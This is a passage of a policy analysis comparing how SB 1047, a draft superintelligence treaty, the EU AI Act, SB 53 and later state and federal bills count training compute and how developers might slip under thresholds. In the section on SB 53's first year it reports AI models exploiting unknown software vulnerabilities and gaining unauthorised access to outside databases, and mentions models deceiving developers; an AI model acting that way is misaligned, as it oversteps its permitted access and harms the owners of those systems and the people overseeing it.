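The June analysis also describes two cases of relabelling that earlier drafts would have allowed. Most duties did not apply to "derivative" models, and the definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied the file to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The definition of a developer also excluded "a computing cluster", so the committee asked whether OpenAI could avoid the duties by buying one and training its next model there. The committee rewrote both definitions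 and made developers responsible for both models and derivatives.

In the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above 10 million dollars, created a new covered model and became its developer. A model fine-tuned with less computation was a "covered model derivative", as were plain copies and copies combined with other software. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 25 percent of the original computation. The two thresholds are close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with 10^27, the earlier draft would have allowed 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning before the result counted as a new model, about eight times the fixed number.

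The committee doubted that either amount was closely related to danger. It noted OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that may be unreliable.

The drafters seem to have made a mistake when they added the $10 million condition to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative as well. Read literally, the definitions meant that a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Most fine-tuned copies would have fallen into this gap, although the original developer's safety tests still had to consider the risks of later modification.

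The final text was stronger against splitting a training run between companies. It defined a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so two firms that agreed to divide a run might have counted as one developer. A separate clause required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliates had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. That clause depended on motive and determined who paid, not whether the model was covered.

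### A treaty that defines training by what it does

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes much broader definitions. Its researchers Scher and colleagues want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every cognitive task. A full draft treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired the proposal.

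Article II of the If Anyone Builds It draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by a search or learning method. Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition depends on what the computation does to the parameters, so calling a run an experiment does not exempt it. All further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which has a lower limit.

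The draft treaty's counting rule also prevents developers from reducing their total by changing number format. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and they usually work faster with shorter ones. The draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If equivalence is proportional to length, 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers still count as 10^24, not half that, and 10^24 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10^24.

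*Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft sets the limits:

| Computation in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report to the treaty's agency before starting |
| Above 10^24, or above 10^23 for post-training | Banned |

The report must include all the training code and an estimate of total computation, and the agency's staff must have supervised access to the data. If the staff don't respond within 30 days, the run is approved, but they may extend the deadline repeatedly. They can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

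The draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so enforcers would have little need to investigate intent. As a further safeguard, it bars anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 such chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

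### Restricting the research as well

A limit on computation would still lose force as algorithms improved. If the computation needed fell 3-fold each year, a developer could match the result of a banned run of 10^24 operations with only 10^22 after a little over four years, without telling anyone. SB 1047's performance clause dealt with this by letting the limit fall. Scher and colleagues reject that as a lasting solution for a treaty, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips until even ordinary computers could train dangerous AI. They also worry about sudden inventions and about kinds of AI that need far less computation.

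Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty aims to stop research that makes substitution possible. It restricts improvements to the methods behind leading models if these would make the models more capable or make AI cheaper to develop or use. It also restricts training methods for distributed or consumer hardware, research into AI beyond machine learning, and advances in AI chip manufacturing and design. A research controls division would classify each activity as "controlled", which means monitored, or "banned". Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

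The restriction covers ordinary work. The restricted methods include data selection, training algorithms and the way software divides text into tokens. A doctoral student who finds a cheaper way to run a translation model has improved the efficiency of AI use, and a chip engineer who saves electricity has designed a more efficient AI chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may be "somewhat broad within AI", though they hope its effects elsewhere will be negligible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop. That would make enforcement more practical, but the text is not limited to those people.

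Under the draft treaty, researchers can ask the division whether their work is restricted, and the division may reinterpret or change the categories. The treaty's technical secretariat may change the compute thresholds, and two thirds of its executive council may exempt safe activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A researcher could therefore get an answer before starting, which was not possible under SB 1047's performance clause. But the division could widen the categories later, so a project that was allowed when it began might be banned before it finished.

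Whether such breadth is justified depends heavily on the risk of human extinction, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable even at 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower has little reason to accept a ban on publishing better algorithms. The definition of a training run doesn't depend on that argument, though, and an ordinary reporting law could adopt it with few drawbacks.

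### The worked example under both texts

For SB 1047, T is again 10^26 operations. The treaty has two relevant limits, so the table shows results for T at the reporting limit of 10^22 and at the ban threshold of 10^24.

| Version | SB 1047, May text, in 2026 | SB 1047, final text | Treaty, T = 10^22 | Treaty, T = 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: renamed stage | Covered: 0.8T is already enough | Covered if 1.1T costs over $100 million | Probably not reportable: two runs below T | Banned: 0.3T is over the post-training limit |
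| B: another company does the stage | Covered, for the same reason | As in A, if the two companies act in concert | As in A | Banned, whichever company does it |
| C: distilled from an older model | Covered at 3-fold, but perhaps exempt as a derivative | Not covered: 0.2T is below the limit | Not reportable | Reportable, or banned if it starts from trained parameters |

The May text works well in Versions A and B, whether or not anyone adds the second stage, because 8 × 10^25 operations in 2026 are more than enough to match the 2024 standard, even at the slowest rate in Ho's range. Under the final text, the answer depends on the cost of 1.1T, which is 110 million dollars by Foley & Lardner's estimate and 77 million by Heim and Koessler's.

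The treaty is weakest at its reporting limit, because it defines post-training as a separate run and has no clause that adds successive runs together. A developer could therefore perform 0.8 × 10^22 operations in pre-training and 0.3 × 10^22 afterwards without filing anything, although an inspector might argue that the two were one process. The treaty avoids this problem at its upper limit by setting the post-training ban ten times lower.

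In Version C, a developer could have argued under the bill's May text that a distilled model was a derivative and so exempt from most duties, because the text excluded only "entirely independently trained" models from that category. The treaty would at least reveal the distillation when T is 10^24, because the developer would have to hand over its training code and let inspectors examine its data before starting.

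## The EU AI Act: a number, a regulator's power to designate, and rules for counting

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines a compute threshold, a general test of capability, and a procedure for adding models that the threshold misses. The American drafters mostly used these methods separately. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, regulates large models through its AI Office.

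The act calls a covered model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaches until 2 August 2026.

### A presumption at 10^25

Under Article 51, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, a general-purpose model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article's next paragraph presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative compute is greater than 10^25 operations. *Legal Considerations* notes that, unlike the interim American limit, this threshold is sufficient but not necessary for coverage.

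The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This resembles the performance clause in California's SB 1047, which fixed the standard at the 2024 level. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the European standard as rising with the leading models, but the threshold of 10^25 stays the same until someone changes it. Each year it therefore covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced, and their providers have to argue that these models should not be covered.

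The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. In practice, though, the Commission is committed to the interpretation in the guidelines, because it has announced that it will enforce the act accordingly.

One footnote in them greatly reduces the effect of the capability test on reporting. The Commission had not yet specified which benchmark results would show high-impact capabilities. Until it does, a provider has to notify only after crossing 10^25 or after a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer with a very capable new model at half the threshold doesn't have to file anything.

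A model also has to be general-purpose, and the guidelines use a second, much lower number to help decide this. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines make exceptions where this test would give an absurd result. They exclude a system that only transcribes speech, even at 10^24 operations, and include an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23.

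### Notice before training starts

According to the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page as of 27 July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met".

That last phrase means the duty can apply before training begins. Developers allocate computing power ahead of a large pre-training run, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the cumulative total before it starts. An estimate above 10^25 starts the two-week period for notification. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep monitoring actual and expected use for as long as the model exists, and notify when the total looks reasonably likely to cross the limit. In the notice, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how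 it was calculated.

A developer that plans two stages from the outset therefore has to add them together in its first estimate. If it decides on the second stage later, that decision can start the two weeks. The case is harder when a developer only vaguely intends to train the model further. Whether it "knew" would depend on its budgets, chip reservations and internal messages.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will meet the compute threshold. The Act allows two weeks to notify, so the deadline would fall between a week before the run starts and a week after. The researchers wrote the study, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and relied partly on informal talks with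 employees of AI companies.

A notice at that point contains little about risk. Erben and colleagues would prefer three filings, with a first notice once the developer has allocated its computing power, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. The regulator would get better information, but the developer would have to file three times for a model that may turn out to be unremarkable.

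### How a provider can argue its way out

With its notification, a provider can argue to the Commission that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Under the guidelines, the provider should support this argument with benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and a description of the model's design, size and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

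A provider can't escape classification by promising to make a dangerous model refuse dangerous requests. On the Commission's reading, such a model still poses the risk, and the safeguard is a way of managing it. Executive Order 14110 took the same position in its broad definition.

Filing arguments doesn't suspend the duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. This removes the incentive to file a weak argument to gain time. But even the developer of a plainly mediocre model must comply in full while it waits, and the article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the facts change substantially after the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again.

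The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. In principle, that should make the procedure easier to use as the largest training runs grow, because a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leading models every year.

### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The act's own explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, is that this power complements the threshold by covering models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

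Annex XIII lists seven criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page gives the first few: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, and the model's types of input and output. The others include benchmark performance and the number of users. For computation, the Commission may also consider the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. This helps against a developer that has divided its count among several projects, because relabelling the work barely changes the electricity bill.

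The annex sets no weights or minimum values for the criteria, so a developer below the threshold cannot calculate whether it is at risk of designation. It doesn't have to, because its duties under this kind of designation start only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

This fairness causes delay. A developer that distils a strong model with very little counted compute has no systemic-risk duties until the Commission notices the model, collects evidence and decides to designate it. By then the model may be near the end of its commercial life.

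The rule for models above the threshold is harsher. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model anyway, the duties date back to the day the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. Hiding a reportable model is therefore far riskier than redesigning it so that it isn't reportable.

A provider designated under the annex can request a reassessment after six months, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

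### Changing the number

Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, laws it makes under powers granted by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. This is a wider power than SB 1047's final text gave its agency.

There is less agreement about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it are that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed alarming, and that the AI Office can examine only a limited number of models. Erben and colleagues favour raising it to 10^26, because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models,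 with designation covering the exceptions.

They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also suggest tying it to the leading models, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25. Such a threshold would stay current, but it might change halfway through a developer's project because a competitor had announced a larger run. Competitors also don't always publish their figures.

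The EU amended the act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a note from the law firm Mayer Brown, mainly describes delays to the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and a new ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The official text of Article 52 marks no changes from the Omnibus.

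### One model and its provider

The Commission's guidelines define the life of a model, whereas Commerce's proposal in the United States never specified where one training run ended and the next began. A model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Everything done to it afterwards by the provider, or by someone else on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. Giving a later stage of development a new code name therefore does not make it a different model.

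The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If company A hires company B to build a model and then sells it, A is the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Because the duty falls on the company that places the model on the market rather than the one that operates the chips, it is harder to divide among contractors than a duty on whoever is "conducting" a run.

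Matters get more complicated when an unrelated company modifies the model. Hardly anyone thinks that a hospital which fine-tunes a model on its own records should answer for the whole thing. The guidelines make the modifier a provider only if it changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. As an indication of this they use a ratio:

modification compute > 1/3 × original training compute.

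If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

Often the modifier won't know how much computation went into the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. If the original was trained with 10^27 operations, a modifier that knows this can add up to 3.3 × 10^26 before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't know can add only a hundredth as much. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, but the original developer can inconvenience its customers by not disclosing it.

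The one-third limit is generous compared with the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the American order. The Commission justifies a relative limit by arguing that training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. It offers no experiment to show that a model changes significantly at 33 percent and not at 10. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

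The guidelines also don't fully settle who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the original developer's servers without holding the parameters. Control of the parameters is an important factor, but each case is assessed individually.

### Which operations count

The general rule for the 10^25 threshold is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and making synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model has written.

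Under the guidelines, developers also count the computation used to generate examples they reject. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. A developer that merges existing models or starts from existing parameters adds the computation that produced them. Every operation counts the same whatever its number format, so developers don't need to make the kind of conversion that the draft treaty prescribes.

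Providers may exclude safety tests and other evaluations, research whose only result is what the staff learned, and recalculations done to save memory. They may also exclude the training of auxiliary models, such as the one that scores answers in reinforcement learning, but not the running of that scoring model, which helps to shape the new parameters. So the 32 chips that the developer of *Thomson* kept running to score answers would probably belong in the total.

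Two of the exclusions look easy to exploit. One covers the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which does not count because nobody can reliably tell such data apart from the rest of the internet. A developer could use 3 × 10^24 operations to generate data, publish it, and train on it the next day. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which is a deterrent but perhaps not always a sufficient one.

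The other concerns failures. Rejected samples count, but a failed experiment in generating data does not if the developer discards the results. In the example above, the developer might generate its 100 samples in ten batches, keep the best batch, and record the other nine as failed experiments, even though this is almost the same work as generating all 100 and rejecting most of them.

The largest exclusion is the training of a "parent" model used for distillation. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue instead for counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and abandoned versions. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of under 6 million dollars. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.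 They argue that a law allowing this kind of accounting would encourage developers to move costs into whatever the rules exempt.

They make exceptions for work done only to reduce risks to society, and for open models and data that a developer gets free from others, partly because nobody can trace what went into them. But anything the developer itself published within, say, six months of starting the project would still count. This would close the gap for published synthetic data and stop a developer from releasing a half-trained model and then claiming the exception for it.

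| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counted | Counted |
| Published synthetic data | Not counted | Counted if the same developer released it recently |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Counted, unless it was a free, open model |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Generally not counted | Counted if part of the project |
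| Tests made only for safety | Not counted | Not counted, with a written justification |

Casper and colleagues also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, whose 2024 guidance would count only the end-to-end training of the final model and leave out discarded branches. The Commission's position ended up somewhere between theirs and the Forum's.

Counting the whole project's compute protects better against evasion, but it is hard to do before the project ends. A developer cannot forecast how many experiments will fail. It would also have to divide shared research among projects, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity will remain. If one large teacher model is used to train ten small student models, counting the teacher's compute in full toward each student would make all ten reportable, while splitting it ten ways might leave all ten below the threshold.

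They propose an itemised report in which the developer lists what it counted, estimated and left out, and why. An auditor can challenge individual entries more easily than a single total. They also propose separate thresholds for cost and computation, either of which would trigger the law, because developers can trade one for the other. For instance, having human experts write training examples costs a lot of money but uses no computation.

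### Checking a declared figure

The guidelines let a provider estimate its total from the hardware or from the model's design, and accept an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure. Erben and colleagues propose that providers be required to report both estimates so that the regulator can compare them.

Suppose a developer reports a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Suppose its records also show 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 60 days. At 40 percent of their top speed, they would have performed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Either the chips averaged only 28 percent of their top speed, which can happen, or they spent some of the time on work missing from the first estimate, such as generating data. An inspector could ask about the discrepancy, though it doesn't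 prove that the first estimate left anything out.

Erben and colleagues suggest a second check, based on performance: closer scrutiny of any model that does far better than scaling laws predict from its declared training compute. But a clever new training method would produce the same result.

The EU currently relies on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Cloud companies could confirm a customer's chip use, but it is unclear whether the act gives regulators the authority to demand this, and the companies may resist to protect their customers' confidentiality. Cloud records, registers of large clusters, suspiciously good benchmark results and whistleblowers might expose some undeclared training, but Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive detection is feasible without new laws or international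 agreements.

### Similarity as a way to lighter duties

The provider of a covered model can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes as voluntary. The code contains a similarity test that works in the developer's favour, since a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk.

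The reference model must generally have been through the code's full risk assessment already, and the company must know it well. The new model should score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. If it passes, the company can skip some of the work, notably having independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk. The model remains covered, and the company must still tell the Commission about it.

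When a similarity test extends a duty, companies have a reason to dispute the resemblance, and the regulator has to prove it. Here resemblance spares the company a full assessment, so the company wants to show it and has the evidence. If the resemblance is doubtful, the company does the full assessment, so vague wording costs it some money but doesn't expose it to a penalty. The danger is a series of models in which each is nearly the same as the last, but the tenth is much more capable than the first. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model should prevent most of that.

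### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate models itself and order a model withdrawn from the market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office seems in no hurry to use these powers. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises answers in which the office said it relied mainly on technical "compliance dialogues" with companies. It expected these to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

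This is a sensible way to enforce rules that leave so much to judgment, but it makes them hard to assess from outside. Providers file their notifications through a confidential platform, and a dialogue needn't end in a published decision. Article 52 does require the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. The list can show how many models are covered, but not how many developers stopped just below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations. The earlier count of fewer than 20 organisations above the threshold at the end of 2024 is only a rough guide to the number of models, since one organisation can have several.

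### The worked example at 10^25

With T at 10^25, the developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning.

| Version | Total under the guidelines | Who has to notify |
|---|---|---|
| A: renamed stage | 1.1T | The developer, within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass T |
| B: another company does the stage | 1.1T | The developer if the other company works for it; otherwise probably the other company |
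| C: distilled from an older model | 0.2T, plus any private data generated for it | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the model |

Version A is the clearest success for the European approach, though two doubts remain. First, the act's recital on cumulative compute refers to work done "prior to deployment". A developer might release the model at 0.8T, add the other 0.3T afterwards, and argue in court that the guidelines exceed the law by counting training after release. Second, the 30 percent margin for error could delay the filing. A true total of 1.1T is within that margin for any estimate above about 0.85T, so a developer could honestly forecast 0.9T and file nothing at first, though it would have to correct the figure as its records came in.

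In Version B, if the second company is independent, the outcome depends on the ratio. Its 0.3T is 37.5 percent of the original 0.8T, just over a third, so it becomes the provider of a model that now totals 1.1T. If it had used 0.25T, the ratio would have been 31 percent and it would not have become a provider, even though the finished model would total 1.05T. The first company's version would also be below the threshold. Two companies could reach nearly 1.33T this way before anyone had to notify. They would have to be truly independent, since work done on the first company's behalf counts towards its total, and the Commission could still designate the finished model.

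Version C depends on whether the distilled model counts as new. If it does, the developer leaves out the 2T used to train its teacher, and the total is far below the threshold. But the guidelines also treat whatever a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as part of the same model, and they mention distillation as one reason for this broad definition. The Commission could therefore argue that the small model is a later form of the large one and shares its status. The explicit exclusion for parent models supports the opposite reading, and a developer would certainly rely on it. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, the total would be 2.2T unless the older model was a free, open one covered by the exemption.

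## California, New York, Illinois and the federal bills of 2026

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed a lighter law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as the first state law designed to deal with potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The law does not require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, and it leaves companies to work out much of the detail as they establish good practice.

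New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and several members of Congress proposed federal ones in 2026. Most of these laws and bills keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and add a test of the company's size.

### What SB 53 counts

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning, and the Commerce Department's proposal did not specify whether each stage was a separate run. SB 53 resolves both points for a developer that does all the work itself.

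The law is much less detailed than the European Commission's guidelines. It has no rule for synthetic data, rejected samples, abandoned versions or the teacher model used in distillation. It also doesn't define "material modifications", so the term has its ordinary meaning, which is broad enough to cover adding new parameters to a trained model.

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the limit. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training. A hospital that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become one, because it used very little computation itself.

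The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by or shares a controller with another, "directly or indirectly". A company above the threshold therefore cannot avoid these duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. But an independent laboratory that raises billions from investors and has no revenue is not a large developer, however big its models are.

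### Release, internal use and accidents

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations. Two concern whistleblowers inside the company, and the other four require documents that the public or the state can read.

| What triggers it | Who must act | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
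| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | A public transparency report |
| Internal use of a frontier model | Large developers | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| A critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | A report to the same office within 15 days, or notice within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
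| The company's size | Large developers | A published safety framework, reviewed at least once a year |
| The start of a training run | Nobody | Nothing |

SB 53 does not require developers to report a training run itself. If a large developer is already using a new model internally, California officials may first learn of the model from one of the quarterly summaries. A smaller developer could train a frontier model and use it internally for a year without filing anything, if it had no reportable accident.

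This makes the law easy to comply with and removes much of the reason to disguise a run while it is under way. But the state cannot check a developer's arithmetic. A company that puts its total at 0.95 × 10^26 operations does not have to file a release report on that model, so no official sees how it reached the figure.

### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. To keep developers from avoiding the rules by substituting a distilled model, the act also counted any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

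The clause would have worked well on Version C of the worked example, with T at 10^26. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, the older model's 2T cost about $140 million and the distillation about $14 million, well above the clause's thresholds of $100 million and $5 million. Because the clause followed the model's origin, a developer could not avoid it by training efficiently, and the $5 million floor protected students and small firms. But the clause depended on knowing what the teacher model was. A company that distilled a competitor's model from its published answers might not have known whether the competitor had spent $100 million.

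The legislature seems to have removed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced most of its definitions with wording close to California's.

New York instead added a register. In November 2026 it opened a portal where large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. From then on, according to The Paypers, they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new state office, DIGIT, will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state can also act against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson would not explain how.

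The register lists companies, so New York will know which firms to question but not necessarily what they are training. It still improves on the Commerce Department's 2024 survey, which went only to developers the department had already identified.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, modelling it on the California and New York laws, according to KPMG (2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits. These become annual from 2028, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor with access to internal records might notice that two projects with different names were stages of the same model. These accounts of the New York and Illinois laws list no duty to notify the state of a training run, so both laws appear to match California's in this respect.

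CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state bills, including proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks describe how a company handles risk in general, so the government may not learn from even an excellent one whether a very large training run began last week.

### The first year

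SB 53's first year has produced more evidence about its definition of an accident than about its compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, says there are now documented cases of AI models exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, risks once considered hypothetical.

SB 53 would not require developers to report many such events. Theft of a model's parameters, or loss of control over a model, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model breaks into another company's database and hurts nobody, its developer must report the incident only if the model also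 deceived the developer in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

They also list which companies the law should cover among the choices California makes at the start of implementation. They defend the general approach, in which companies disclose what they do and the state checks it, because officials otherwise have to choose between regulating too early and waiting too long. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a similar view of all three state laws, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for disclosure but not for the 10^26 threshold, which is itself a detailed rule that the technology can make outdated.

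On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that California go further by setting baseline safety standards and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also lists wider incident reporting, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Testing a model during training requires knowing that the training is happening, so the testing recommendation would probably require the notice that SB 53 lacks. The legislature would have to enact these proposals.

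### How a leading model can end up below the limit

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, its next flagship, that August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and perhaps less than 10^26 operations. It attributes the drop to OpenAI getting better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. It expected the drop to be temporary.

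OpenAI does not publish these figures, so the estimate could be wrong. If it is right, it shows that a model can fall below a reporting limit without its developer trying to evade the rules. No American law set a reporting limit at 10^26 when GPT-5 came out, and OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to train the model as it did. If SB 53 had been in force and the total was under 10^26, even counting reinforcement learning as SB 53 does, GPT-5 would not have been a frontier model under the law, and OpenAI could have released it without a transparency report.

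If GPT-4.5 had crossed the limit, OpenAI would have remained a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model and contains no end date. Its published framework would also have remained in force, but its best model would not have been covered.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead its six sponsors. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, they introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day.

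The bill takes most of its definition of a frontier model from SB 53, including the rule that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count. The sponsors' text of 22 July appears to print the limit as "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the number as 10^26, so this is plainly a typesetting error.

On top of this the bill adds two size tiers, each of which keeps the duties of the tier below.

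| Tier | Test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Public report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summary of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

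The spending test includes protections against some obvious accounting tricks. Spending counts whether a company books it as an expense or as an investment, and it includes security and evaluation as well as training. Companies recalculate the total for the preceding 36 months on the first day of every month, so moving an invoice from December to January changes very little.

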